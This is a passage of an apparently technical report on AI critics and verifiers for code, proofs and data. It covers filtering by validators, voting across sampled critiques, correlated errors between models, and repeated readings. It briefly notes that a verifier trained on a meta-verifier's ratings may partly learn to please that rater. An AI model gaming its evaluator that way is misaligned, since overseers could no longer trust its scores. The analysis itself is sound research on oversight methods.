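Mathematical experts rated a set of analyses on this scale, and the meta-verifier learned to predict their ratings. The researchers then trained the verifier with a reward for accurate proof scores, multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the proof scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier produced these ratings itself, so part of the gain may come from the verifier learning what this meta-verifier rates highly.

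The ratings are also a poor measure of missed flaws. The meta-verifier's instructions tell it to accept an analysis that reports no problems, even if the proof contains obvious errors. The reward for an accurate proof score discourages the verifier from passing a flawed proof. But once the verifier has reported one fatal error and given the proof a score of 0, neither reward encourages it to look for others.

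The researchers also used the meta-verifier as a filter when labelling new proofs. They sampled several analyses of each proof and ran the meta-verifier several times on each analysis that reported problems. An analysis counted as valid if most of the checks confirmed its findings. If enough valid analyses gave the proof the lowest score, that score became its label. If no reported problem passed the checks, the proof was labelled correct. The researchers discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training, and the researchers report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement. Because that agreement was measured on labels for whole proofs, it doesn't show how often the meta-verifier rejected real problems.

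Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) directly measured the real flaws lost to filtering in code review. *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* tested an automated reviewer on past code changes that had caused losses at a large video company. Several models wrote comments, another merged them, and a "validator" reread the code and rescored each comment from 1 to 7 on whether it was a nitpick, whether the problem was fake and how serious the problem was. In the main tests, the same language model filled every role.

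The table shows the results before and after validation. "False alarms" means the share of comments that were irrelevant or wrong, averaged over the code changes.

| Model | Known bugs found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.1% → 20.0% | 87.8% → 75.4% |
| Mistral Large 123B | 26.7% → 26.7% | 91.1% → 87.1% |
| Qwen2 72B | 40.0% → 26.7% | 91.2% → 90.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20.0% → 2.2% | 84.4% → 37.0% |

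Only Mistral Large removed false alarms without losing any known bugs, and its improvement was small. Validation by Qwen2 was hardly better than deleting comments at random, since it lost a third of the known bugs and barely changed the share of false alarms. Llama 3.1 70B lost nearly all the known bugs. Its false-alarm figure looks good partly because code changes left with no comments apparently count as having no false alarms.

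The percentages are consistent with a test set of only 45 code changes, in which case the number of known bugs the 405B model caught fell from 14 to 9. All the models date from 2024, so the exact losses are weak evidence of how many real bugs current critics would lose.

Lu and colleagues give several reasons why validators rejected valid comments, including problems inherited from earlier stages, small errors in a comment's position, limits on input length and random variation in scores. A validator may therefore delete a comment that describes a real bug but points to the wrong line.

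They also tested simpler cut-offs on the comments of a single reviewer. Removing comments that scored 4 or less on the nitpick or fake-problem question reduced the share of known bugs found from 37.0% to 33.3%, and false alarms from 94.4% to 92.0%. Keeping the three most serious comments instead of five reduced the share of known bugs found from 25.9% to 17.8%, but false alarms only from 90.2% to 90.0%. At that point, the severity score barely separated the real bugs from the other comments.

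A filter can be highly accurate and still remove real flaws. If 90% of warnings are false, a filter that deletes every warning is 90% accurate, even though it removes every real flaw. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) tested filters for warnings from conventional bug-finding software. The best filter was 93% to 94% accurate, but its recall was below the 90% that companies expect, so the study recommends keeping some manual review.

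Companies may still have good reason to prefer a strict filter. Sun and colleagues put precision ahead of recall because developers who receive too many comments tend to ignore them all. Their reviewer reached 75.0% precision, but precision does not measure how many real flaws the filter deleted.

Kleene, a reviewer used at the Japanese company GA technologies, records the comments it withholds, which makes it easier to investigate whether real flaws were lost. It shows a comment only if it judges that the issue could cause a fault or future maintenance problems, that the issue affects others who write similar code, and that the reasons would persuade the developer. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kleene withheld 5,590 of 13,287 comments, or 42%. The company could have people check a sample of the withheld comments for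 real flaws.

### Checks that bring new evidence

A second model that reads the same text may make the same mistake as the critic. *Refute-or-Promote* describes a case in which more than 80 AI agents agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a serious flaw, even though some of them had been assigned to argue against the claim. The flaw would supposedly have let an attacker decrypt messages by observing how the software responded to altered ones. A single practical test showed that it did not exist.

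More readings may not help, as an invented example shows. Suppose the critic reports 60 real flaws and 60 fabricated ones, and 40 of the fabrications come from a misreading that the checker shares. The checker passes 90% of the real flaws, 90% of those 40 fabrications and 10% of the other 20. A practical test passes 95% of the real flaws and 10% of the fabrications, whatever caused them.

| Checks applied | Real flaws left | Fabrications left | Precision |
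|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60 | 50% |
| One rereading | 54 | 38 | 59% |
| Two rereadings | 48.6 | 32.6 | 60% |
| One rereading, then the test | 51.3 | 3.8 | 93% |

The first rereading helps because it removes mistakes that the checker does not share. The second removes a tenth of the remaining real flaws and barely improves precision, because the checker also accepts most of the remaining fabrications. The test gives a different result because its errors do not depend on how either model interpreted the code.

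*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) tests a filter of this kind, EVIDENT, on 200 warnings about possible bugs, of which 40 were confirmed bugs and 160 were false alarms. A language model prepares the code for Eva, a program that works out which values the variables can take and then tries to show that the reported error cannot occur. With GPT-5.5 as the language model, EVIDENT removed 102 of the 160 false alarms and kept all 40 bugs.

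If the one unresolved warning stays in the list, precision rises from 20% to 41% with no loss of recall. Removing the same share of warnings at random would have deleted about 20 of the 40 bugs. But with only 40 bugs in the sample, a filter that deletes up to about 7% of real bugs could still keep them all at least 5% of the time.

Apart from the unresolved one, the 57 false alarms that EVIDENT kept remained because Eva could not establish that safety checks or relationships present in the code ruled out the reported errors. The choice of language model mattered mainly because weaker models left more warnings unresolved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 left 14, while GPT-5.4 mini left 47.

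New evidence can also reveal flaws that the critic missed, as Dong's study of scientific data shows. The study used 280 small tables of measurements, each with a description of its columns and units. Half were clean, and the other half each contained one of seven inserted faults, with 20 tables per fault. Dong compared an AI auditor, which read each table four times, with a rule-based validator written from the descriptions before the tables existed. The validator checked for duplicate rows, impossible negative values, numbers outside the stated range, placeholder values and suspicious rounding.

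| Method | Faulty tables flagged (of 140) | Clean tables flagged (of 140) |
|---|---|---|
| Validator | 92 | 0 |
| AI auditor | 65 | 4 |
| Either one | 112 | 4 |

Adding the validator to the auditor raised recall from 46% to 80% without adding false positives. Adding the auditor to the validator caught 20 more faulty tables but also added 4 false positives. Flagging the same share of tables at random would have caught only one or two faulty ones.

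The auditor and the validator complemented each other by finding different faults. The auditor missed all 20 tables with duplicated rows, which a program can find by comparing rows. But it found mixed units and swapped columns that broke none of the validator's rules. In one table, it flagged an average radius of 1.6 picometres as impossible for three atoms whose radii spanned 135 picometres. Someone reading the column description could work this out, but the validator had no rule for it. Neither method caught any of the 20 tables in which Dong had shuffled the target column's values among some of the rows.

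All 4 of the auditor's false positives, and 4 of its flags on faulty tables, were requests for fuller column descriptions, not reports of an inserted fault. If only findings about the inserted fault count, the auditor caught 61 tables and the two methods together caught 110, with no false positives. The choice of inserted faults favours the validator, because its rules were certain to catch four of the seven kinds. Real data may contain more faults that no rule covers.

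Simple programs could also refute many fabricated claims. A different auditor, based on the model that had written the code in Dong's other experiments, flagged 67 of the 140 clean tables. For at least 48 of these, it made a false claim about the number of rows or fields, a missing column or a cut-off file. A program that counted the rows and columns in the file could have rejected such claims without affecting any true ones.

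A filter should delete a claim only when the evidence contradicts it, not whenever a program fails to confirm it. In Dong's study of scientific reports, an automatic check compared each reported number with the record it came from. It flagged all 49 reports that disagreed with their records, but none of the 25 that matched their records and were still wrong. The study's AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25, usually by working out the result from the code. A filter that required the automatic check to confirm each flag would have deleted all 23 flags.

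## When should voting across sampled critiques help?

A developer who has no test to run can sample several critiques separately from the same critic and keep the claims that enough of them raise. This kind of voting helps when real flaws recur across samples more often than fabricated ones do. It can't remove a mistake that the critic makes every time.

### How a k-of-n vote works

The developer runs the critic *n* times on the same answer, with some randomness in the decoding, and then:

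1. lists every claim from all *n* critiques
2. groups the claims that describe the same flaw
3. counts the critiques behind each group, so that a critique making the same point twice has only one vote
4. keeps the groups with at least *k* votes

The number *k* sets how many of the sampled critiques must make a claim for the reader to see it. At *k* = 1, the union rule, the reader sees every claim that any critique makes. A majority vote requires more than half of the critiques to agree, and unanimity requires all of them. Raising *k* can only remove claims, so recall and the number of fabricated flaws both fall or stay the same.

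Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, used this procedure in its code reviewer, Bugbot. Cursor's *building bugbot* describes eight parallel passes over each code change, with the parts of the change in a different order each time to encourage different lines of reasoning. Bugbot then grouped similar bugs and took what Cursor calls a majority vote. According to *Bug bot efficiency*, a forum post that quotes the steps in full, the vote removed bugs found in only one pass, so a bug had to appear in at least two of the eight passes to be kept. Cursor says voting was one of its most effective early improvements, but the description gives no measured rates.

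### Deciding which claims match

Two critiques rarely describe the same flaw in the same words. For the "/safedir" function, one might describe how an attacker can read files in "/safedir_old", while another describes the path check as too weak. One fix would resolve both, so they should count as votes for the same flaw.

A strict matching rule could separate them. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) treat two short answers as equivalent if each implies the other. The first complaint about "/safedir" implies the second, but the second does not imply the first, because a weak path check could have some other consequence. A looser rule, such as grouping all claims about the same function, would merge these two but also unrelated claims.

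Both kinds of matching error distort the count. Suppose the critic raises a real flaw in 40% of its critiques but describes it in four ways, each appearing in 10% of the critiques. If the matcher treats these as four different flaws, the chance that any of them gets at least three votes out of eight is at most about 15%. With correct matching, the flaw would have a 68% chance.

Wrong merges have the opposite effect. If five unrelated fabrications each appear independently in 10% of critiques, 41% of critiques contain at least one. If a matcher merges all five, the merged group passes a 3-of-8 vote about 70% of the time, while each fabrication alone would pass only 4% of the time. A wrong merge can also hide a real flaw by grouping it under the description of a fabricated one.

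Missed merges do little harm under the union rule, because they only leave duplicates in the critique, but at higher values of *k* they remove real flaws from it. A developer should therefore check the matcher on human-labelled pairs of claims before attributing low recall to the critic.

### Independent samples

Let *q* be a claim's *repeat rate*, the chance that one sampled critique raises it. If the samples are independent, the chance that a particular set of *j* critiques raises the claim and the other *n* − *j* do not is *q*ʲ(1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻ʲ. There are C(*n*, *j*) ways to choose the *j* critiques, so the chance that the claim gets at least *k* votes is

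P(kept) = the sum, for *j* from *k* to *n*, of C(*n*, *j*) *q*ʲ(1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻ʲ.

Suppose an answer has 5 real flaws, each with a repeat rate of 40%, and 20 problems the critic might invent, each with a repeat rate of 10%. The last column is the expected number of real flaws divided by the expected number of claims. These averages hold even if claims within the same critique are not independent.

| Rule | Each real flaw kept | Each fabricated flaw kept | Real flaws as share of claims |
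|---|---|---|---|
| One critique | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| 1-of-8 (union) | 98% | 57% | 30% |
| 2-of-8 | 89% | 19% | 54% |
| 3-of-8 | 68% | 4% | 82% |
| 4-of-8 | 41% | 0.5% | 95% |
| 5-of-8 (majority) | 17% | 0.04% | 99% |

The 3-of-8 rule keeps more real flaws and fewer fabricated ones than a single critique, so the frontier moves outward. The 4-of-8 rule has about the same recall as a single critique, with a twentieth of the fabrications. These gains require eight times as many critiques, plus the matching.

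A true majority vote would be a poor choice here because it discards most of the real flaws. Majority voting suits questions with a right and a wrong answer. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), a single-author theoretical preprint, shows that if each of *n* independent voters is right with probability *p* above ½, the majority is wrong with probability at most exp(−2*n*(*p* − ½)²). The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value.

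The same inequality works for a claim if the threshold *t* = *k*/*n* replaces ½. If a real flaw's repeat rate *q* is above *t*, the probability that a vote deletes it is at most exp(−2*n*(*q* − *t*)²). The same expression limits the chance of keeping a fabrication whose repeat rate is below *t*. The threshold must therefore lie between the two repeat rates. At a threshold of 25%, a 2-of-8 vote keeps 89% of the real flaws and 19% of the fabrications in the example, while a 10-of-40 vote keeps 98% and 0.5%.

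If the developer takes more samples without raising *k*, rare fabrications are more likely to reach *k* votes. A 3-of-30 vote would keep 59% of the fabrications, compared with 4% for 3-of-8.

### When the critic repeats itself

Even when the average repeat rate is 40%, some flaws may repeat far more often than others. In the extreme case, the critic reports 40% of the real flaws every time and never reports the other 60%. If one in ten of its possible fabrications also appears every time and the rest never appear, all eight critiques are identical and voting changes nothing.

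The table compares this extreme with a mixed case, in which the critic always finds 20% of the real flaws, never finds 30%, and finds each of the remaining 50% of flaws 40% of the time. It always makes 5% of the possible fabrications, never makes 45%, and makes each of the remaining 50% of fabrications 10% of the time. On average, the critic still finds 40% of the real flaws and makes 10% of the possible fabrications.

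| Rule | Mixed case: real / fabricated kept | Identical critiques: real / fabricated kept |
|---|---|---|
| One critique | 40% / 10% | 40% / 10% |
| 1-of-8 | 69% / 33% | 40% / 10% |
| 2-of-8 | 65% / 14% | 40% / 10% |
| 3-of-8 | 54% / 7% | 40% / 10% |
| 8-of-8 | 20% / 5% | 40% / 10% |

In the mixed case, 3-of-8 voting still beats a single critique on both measures, but the gain is half as large as before because only half of the flaws vary between samples. No threshold brings fabrications below 5%, and no number of samples raises recall above 70%.

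Aksu proves a more general version of this limit for majority votes. The theorem assumes that the voters are independent and equally accurate once the circumstances they share are fixed. As the number of voters grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the chance that those circumstances push each voter's accuracy below ½. The assumption suits repeated samples from one critic, because they share the same model, prompt and answer and differ only in their random draws. It suits a panel of different models less well, because their accuracies differ.

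By the same argument, voting on claims across many samples keeps almost exactly those whose own repeat rate is above *k*/*n*. It therefore keeps a misreading that recurs in every critique, whatever the threshold, and removes a real flaw that the critic rarely notices. Taking more samples makes that removal more certain if *k*/*n* stays the same.

Dong gives the example of a defect that an auditor has a 2% chance of finding in each reading. All eight readings miss it about 85% of the time, so even the union rule keeps it only about 15% of the time. A 2-of-8 vote would keep it about 1% of the time. If a critic's most valuable catches are subtle bugs like this, voting may delete them.

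One of Dong's auditors, which ran at temperature 0, came close to producing identical critiques. Its verdict changed between readings on only 3 of 110 defective programs.

A developer can check for this pattern before relying on a vote by running the critic eight times on answers with known flaws. If every flaw had a repeat rate of 40%, about 2% of them would appear in none of the critiques and fewer than one in a thousand would appear in all eight. If both shares were larger than this, it would mean that the critic finds some flaws much more easily than others.

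### Do fabricated flaws recur?

Tan and colleagues asked language models science and trivia questions, and called a wrong answer *self-consistent* if it was the model's most likely answer and 15 random samples all agreed with it. As models grew larger, other errors became much rarer, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

They then tested semantic entropy, a method that samples several answers and treats disagreement among them as a sign of error. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors, which is around chance or worse. The score can fall below 0.5 because correct answers sometimes vary, so an error that never varies can look more reliable than a correct answer.

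This failure follows largely from the definition, since the researchers selected errors on which the samples agreed. These errors persist in larger models, which is more informative. Asking the model whether its answer was true also worked less well on them, with AUROC falling by 0.09 to 0.15. But the questions had short answers, the models had at most 72 billion parameters and are old by late 2026, and the sampling temperature of 0.5 was fairly low, which makes repetition more likely. The study does not show how often a fabricated flaw recurs in a critique.

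Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) provide closer evidence in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*. They work for Snyk, which sells a conventional security scanner. They ran five Claude configurations five times each on ten small JavaScript projects and compared the reported vulnerabilities with the scanner's findings. Of the 158 distinct findings that matched the scanner's, 134 appeared in all five runs. Of the 161 that did not match, only 22 appeared in all five runs, and 80 appeared in just one.

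Tal and colleagues did not test voting, but their counts allow a rough estimate of its effect. One run of every configuration on every project produced 71 of the unmatched findings on average, and between 139 and 153 of the matched ones. Requiring all five runs to agree would leave 22 unmatched findings and 134 matched ones, removing about 69% of the unmatched findings and between 3% and 13% of the matched ones.

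The matching rules make that outward move look larger than it is. A finding matched the scanner's if it named the same type of vulnerability, even in a different place. An unmatched finding counted as a repeat only if it named the same type, file and line. If a model reported the same unmatched problem one line lower in the next run, the problem would count as new.

Unmatched findings are not necessarily fabricated either. In one project, all 25 model runs reported an SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker insert commands into a database query. The code built a query from the user's input, but the function that received the query only printed it and returned an empty list. In another project, all 25 runs reported an SQL injection that the scanner had missed and that Tal and colleagues consider probably real. Requiring unanimity would keep both claims, which could account for as many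 as ten of the 22 unmatched findings that appeared in every run.

The false alarm recurred because the code looked like a familiar vulnerability in every run. Other fabricated flaws may have similarly stable causes. Jin and Chen found that reviewers objected to edge cases the requirements left unspecified. Such a gap could prompt the same objection in every sample, although their study did not measure repetition.

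Dong used agreement to filter model-written tests for code. Some of these tests were wrong, because even the benchmark's reference solution failed them. When a program failed a test, Dong checked whether it also failed tests from further, independent generations, and kept the failure if it failed most of them. Wrong tests caused 12.2% of the remaining failures (interval 3.6% to 22.6%), far above the study's limit of 2%. A simpler rule that needed no further generations left 12.8%, so the extra votes made almost no difference.

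### Votes from different models

A second critic may not share a mistake that the first makes repeatedly. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found much more overlap on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with the 33% expected from picking randomly among the wrong options. On another leaderboard, with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies.

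The two studies measured different things. Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, which leaves out the cases where a second model would help most. Tan and colleagues included questions that the second model got right, and counted an error as repeated only if the second model made it in every sample. Multiple-choice questions also give every model the same tempting wrong answers, whereas a critic has to invent its own.

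Researchers often summarize shared errors as an *effective number of votes*. If the errors of *n* equally accurate voters have an average correlation of γ, the share of voters who are wrong varies as much as it would among

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)γ)

independent voters. However large *n* becomes, this number cannot exceed 1/γ. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters count as about ten. The same formula applies to repeated samples from one critic. In the mixed case above, γ is 0.5 for both real and fabricated flaws, so eight critiques count as about 1.8.

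In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. On these items, 51% of the errors were incorrect "contradiction" labels, although only 16.5% of the correct labels were contradictions. The models therefore shared a tendency to report nonexistent conflicts, which is close to fabricating the same flaw.

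Varying the prompt helps less than varying the model. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online products, combined 21 judge configurations. Their errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, and the panel was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent votes, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

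A panel with a low effective number can still be useful, as *SynthAVE*'s panel was more accurate than any of its members. The effective number measures how much the vote varies, not how often the result is right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Weaker models' votes also counted as much as the best model's, which could lower the panel's score even without shared errors.

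Agreement among reviewers can also filter out a real flaw. *Refute-or-Promote* reports that, in the same project that produced the false OpenSSL alarm, reviewers unanimously rejected a suspected flaw in the software library lcms2. A person later revived the claim, and it became a publicly listed vulnerability. This single case does not show how often such mistakes happen.

If a developer uses two critics, the rule for combining their votes matters. Suppose each critic writes four critiques, and the first always makes a particular misreading that the second never makes. The misreading gets four of the eight votes and passes a 3-of-8 rule. Requiring at least one vote from each critic instead would remove it. If both critics have the repeat rates given earlier and the samples are independent, this rule would keep 76% of the real flaws and 12% of the ordinary fabrications, compared with 68% and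 4% for 3-of-8. But it would also remove every real flaw that only one critic can detect, and keep any misreading that both make.

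## What happened when critics were run many times?

Running a critic again usually catches more flaws and raises more false alarms. Experiments on code and mathematical proofs have measured both effects. Much of the gain in flaws caught came from accepting more false alarms, so a single, less cautious reading might have achieved something similar.

### Repeated readings of short programs

Dong applied the union rule to short Python programs. The main auditor, GPT-5.6 Terra, flagged 10.7% of the defective programs in an average reading and 30.0% across eight readings combined. Its false-positive rate rose from about 4.5% to 16.0%. The 4.5% is inferred from the published ratio of 1.68 points of recall gained for each extra point of false positives between one reading and eight.

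If every reading had the same 10.7% chance of flagging each defective program, eight independent readings would have caught about 60% of them. The same calculation predicts a false-positive rate of about 31%. Both actual rates were about half as high, because GPT-5.6 Terra kept flagging the same programs. It flagged 33 defective programs in all, 17 of them in only one reading and the other 16 in an average of about five of the eight readings.

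Recall kept rising with more readings, but by smaller amounts. The fourth reading added 2.9 points and the eighth added 1.9. Dong had decided in advance to call the curve flat only if the last reading added less than one point. A curve fitted to the results levels off at 31.5%, though the preprint describes that limit as an extrapolation.

Flagging extra programs at random until the false-positive rate reached 16.0% would have raised recall from 10.7% to only about 21%, so the extra readings carried some information. A harder test is whether eight readings beat a single reading by a less cautious auditor. Signal detection theory gives a rough way to estimate this. Suppose the auditor gives each program a suspicion score and flags every program above a threshold. Suppose also that the scores follow two normal curves with the same spread, one for correct programs and one, centred higher, for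 defective programs. The distance between the two centres, in standard deviations, is

d′ = z(recall) − z(false-positive rate)

where z(*x*) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share *x* of the area to its left. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Lowering the threshold raises recall and the false-positive rate but leaves d′ unchanged. An auditor that separates defective programs from correct ones more reliably has a higher d′.

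The table gives d′ for several of Dong's results, calculated from the two rates.

| Auditor | Readings | Recall | False-positive rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1 | 10.7% | 4.5% | 0.45 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 4 | 21.2% | 11.0% | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8 | 30.0% | 16.0% | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, extra sentence in rulebook | 8 | 60.9% | 36.7% | 0.62 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 32.7% | 10.7% | 0.80 |
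| Three models pooled | 20 | 48.2% | 36.0% | 0.31 |

GPT-5.6 Terra's d′ is almost the same with one, four and eight readings. By this estimate, repetition moved the auditor along its frontier, and a single reading with a lower threshold would have done about as well as eight. The estimate depends on the assumption about normal curves, and with only 110 defective programs, small differences in d′ mean little. A developer may have no direct way to lower a critic's threshold, and repeated reading is then at least a simple substitute.

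Rewording the rulebook can make an auditor less cautious. When Dong added the sentence telling the auditor to find what the visible tests do not cover, the auditor flagged 25 of 56 defective programs (45%) in a single reading, instead of 10. The false-positive rate for one reading was 23.6%. These 56 programs seem to have been easier than average, since the auditor caught 18% of them with the old rulebook, compared with 10.7% of all 110. Even so, one reading with the new wording may raise recall with less computation than eight ordinary ones.

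Repetition helped even less on scientific code. On the reworded SciCode task, a single reading flagged 61.7% of defective programs and 19.8% of correct ones, while eight readings flagged 72.8% and 36.0%. Flagging extra programs at random after the first reading, until the false-positive rate matched that of eight readings, would have caught about 69% of defective programs, only about three fewer programs than eight readings caught. The estimated d′ fell from 1.15 with one reading to 0.97 with eight.

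All of these figures count flags, whether or not the auditor found the right problem. Dong kept the full text of the findings for one GPT-5.6 Terra reading of the short Python programs, in which the auditor flagged 9 of the 110 defective programs. Two AI raters judged that between 5 and 7 of these reports described the actual failure, although the raters often disagreed. Dong did not keep the text of all eight readings, so we don't know how often the union named the right flaw.

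### Why temperature-0 auditors gained little

Going from one reading to eight raised recall by 19.3 points for GPT-5.6 Terra, 3.0 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1.8 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. Both Claude models ran at temperature 0, so their later readings mostly repeated the first.

A flat curve therefore does not mean that a model has found everything it could. For one of the Claude auditors, the eighth reading added only 0.23 points, which met Dong's criterion for a flat curve. The model might still have found more with greater randomness in its decoding, but the study did not run the same model at two temperatures. The difference between the models could also come partly from their abilities or from how readily they call a finding a blocker.

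### Pooling readings from different models

Dong also pooled twenty readings: eight by GPT-5.6 Terra, eight by Claude Haiku 4.5 and four by GPT-6 Astra. The pool flagged 48.2% of the defective programs (interval 36.7% to 60.0%) and 36.0% of the correct ones (28.2% to 44.2%).

This was a poor trade. If a developer had started from GPT-5.6 Terra's eight readings and flagged extra programs at random until the false-positive rate reached 36.0%, recall would have been about 47%, almost the same as the pool's. With the extra sentence in its rulebook, GPT-5.6 Terra alone reached 60.9% recall at nearly the same false-positive rate.

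Claude Haiku 4.5, which had also written the programs, accounts for many of the pool's false alarms. The pool wrongly flagged 54 of the 150 correct programs, while GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly flagged 24 and GPT-6 Astra wrongly flagged 16, so at least 14 of the false alarms must have come from Claude Haiku 4.5 alone.

GPT-6 Astra did better alone than in the pool. With four readings, it caught 32.7% of the defective programs at a false-positive rate of 10.7%. That false-positive rate was 5.3 points lower than GPT-5.6 Terra's with eight readings (interval 0.7 to 10.3), but the difference in recall was too uncertain to favour either model. A developer with a fixed budget may do better running a stronger critic a few times than a weaker one many times.

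Even a much larger pool of forty readings by six auditors, including one that used the extra sentence, left 32 of the 110 defective programs unflagged.

### What a second vote would have kept

From the same results, we can estimate the outcome of a 2-of-8 vote, which would flag a program only if at least two of the eight readings flagged it. To do this, we need *s*, the number of programs that exactly one reading flagged. If the eight readings are put in a random order, the one that flagged such a program comes last one time in eight, and only then does the eighth reading add that program to the union. With *N* programs in total, the eighth reading therefore raises the share of programs in the union by *s*/(8*N*) on average.

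For the defective programs, Dong gives *s* as 17, so the gain is 17/(8 × 110), or 1.93 points. For the correct programs, the published ratios of recall to false positives imply a gain of about 1.1 points, so *s* is about 13.

| Rule | Defective programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any of eight readings | 33 of 110 (30.0%) | 24 of 150 (16.0%) |
| At least two of eight | 16 of 110 (14.5%) | about 11 of 150 (7.3%) |

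The vote would have removed 52% of the catches and about 54% of the false alarms. Deleting half of the flags at random would have had almost the same effect, so a second reading's agreement was very weak evidence that a program was defective.

This estimate concerns whole programs. A vote on individual claims would not count two readings as agreeing if they flagged the same program for different reasons. Such a vote would remove more flags of both kinds, but it could still improve the trade-off.

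Voting looked better in the security-scanning results from Tal and colleagues because the models found most of the matching vulnerabilities in every run. GPT-5.6 Terra found about half of its defective programs only once, so any vote that kept them would also have kept false alarms that occurred once.

Voting also seems poorly suited to finding errors in scientific papers. Dong cites SPOT, a 2025 benchmark by Son and colleagues that uses errors serious enough to require a published correction. No model tested on it exceeded 21.1% recall or 6.1% precision, and repeated runs rarely found the same errors, so a vote would discard most of the real errors found.

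### Merging several code reviews

*SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) ran a code reviewer up to ten times on each pull request, then asked a language model to combine the reviews into a better one by keeping valid points and discarding mistaken ones. Unlike a vote, this method can keep a point that only one review makes.

The test used 1,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. Human reviewers had asked for changes to half of the pull requests, with an average of 1.9 changes each. The other half had no known need for changes. A comment counted as correct if it matched a requested change and as a false positive if it matched none.

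When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote and merged the reviews, recall rose from 13.9% with a single review to 30.4% with ten merged reviews, and F1 rose from 15.3% to 21.9%. These figures imply that precision barely changed, from about 16.9% to about 17.1%, so merging improved recall without lowering precision.

The merged reviews were also longer. At constant precision, doubling the number of correct comments doubles the number of false ones. Across the 1,000 pull requests, the false comments rose from about 650 to about 1,400. A developer who can tolerate only a fixed number of false alarms would have to discard many of the merged comments.

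Zeng and colleagues did not ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for a longer list in a single review, so the gain may not have required ten reviews. The model was unusually brief, making only 0.78 comments per pull request. Other models wrote longer single reviews with only slightly lower precision:

| Model and method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, one review | 13.9% | 16.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, ten merged reviews | 30.4% | about 17.1% |
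| Gemini 2.5 Pro, one review | 23.2% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4o, one review | 27.8% | 14.1% |
| GPT-5, one review | 35.9% | 14.7% |

These comparisons are between different models, so they do not show how Gemini 2.5 Flash would have performed with a longer list, but they suggest that precision on this benchmark need not fall much as reviews get longer. Short reviews also limit recall when a pull request has several problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 38.4% of the requested changes in pull requests that needed one change, but only 8.9% in those that needed five or more.

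Separate reviews varied in which flaws they found. When Zeng and colleagues ran the same model five times, only 27 of the benchmark's roughly 950 requested changes were correctly identified in every run. A single Gemini 2.5 Flash review found about 130. Requiring all five reviews to agree would therefore have reduced recall to less than 3%.

Most of the benefit came from the first few reviews. F1 was 20.5% with five merged Gemini 2.5 Flash reviews and 21.9% with ten, although ten cost about twice as much. Five merged Flash reviews cost about 0.37 cents per pull request. A single review by the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro cost 0.59 cents and had a slightly lower F1 of 19.4%. Merging five Pro reviews raised F1 to 23.8%.

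Precision was low partly because the answer key counts a valid comment as false if no human reviewer asked for the change. But many comments were wrong. Zeng and colleagues examined 100 false positives from Gemini 2.5 Pro and attributed 48% to a failure to understand the surrounding code. In one case, Gemini flagged a possible error in unpacking a variable, although the same change had defined the variable as a tuple, which is safe to unpack. A model that merges the reviews without access to the code could not check this.

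### Rejecting a proof when any check finds an error

The union rule suits mathematical proofs because a single serious error can invalidate the whole argument. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, call this approach *pessimistic verification*. The verifier checks a proof several times, and the program rejects the proof if any check finds an error. They tested three versions:

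- *Simple* verification checks the whole proof several times.
- *Vertical* verification divides the proof into short passages and asks the model to examine one passage in each check.
- *Progressive* verification checks the whole proof first, then each half, then each quarter, and so on. It stops checking a proof once it finds an error.

The progressive version saves effort on proofs with obvious errors. With three rounds, it makes at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 checks. A minimum passage length prevents it from dividing the proof too finely.

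In a test on 1,000 competition solutions that people had graded, a single check by GPT-5-mini rejected about 66% of the flawed proofs and 8.3% of the correct ones. Progressive verification with up to seven checks rejected 81.6% of the flawed proofs and 15.0% of the correct ones. Adding random rejections to the single check until it also rejected 15.0% of the correct proofs would have caught only about 69% of the flawed ones.

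By the normal-curve estimate, the single check has a d′ of about 1.80, so with a lower threshold it would catch about 78% of the flawed proofs at a false-positive rate of 15.0%. Progressive verification caught about 4 percentage points more. On a subset of 300 solutions, the same method gives it an advantage of about 5 points. Most of the gain in recall could therefore have come from lowering the threshold, and a smaller part from a better tradeoff between recall and false positives.

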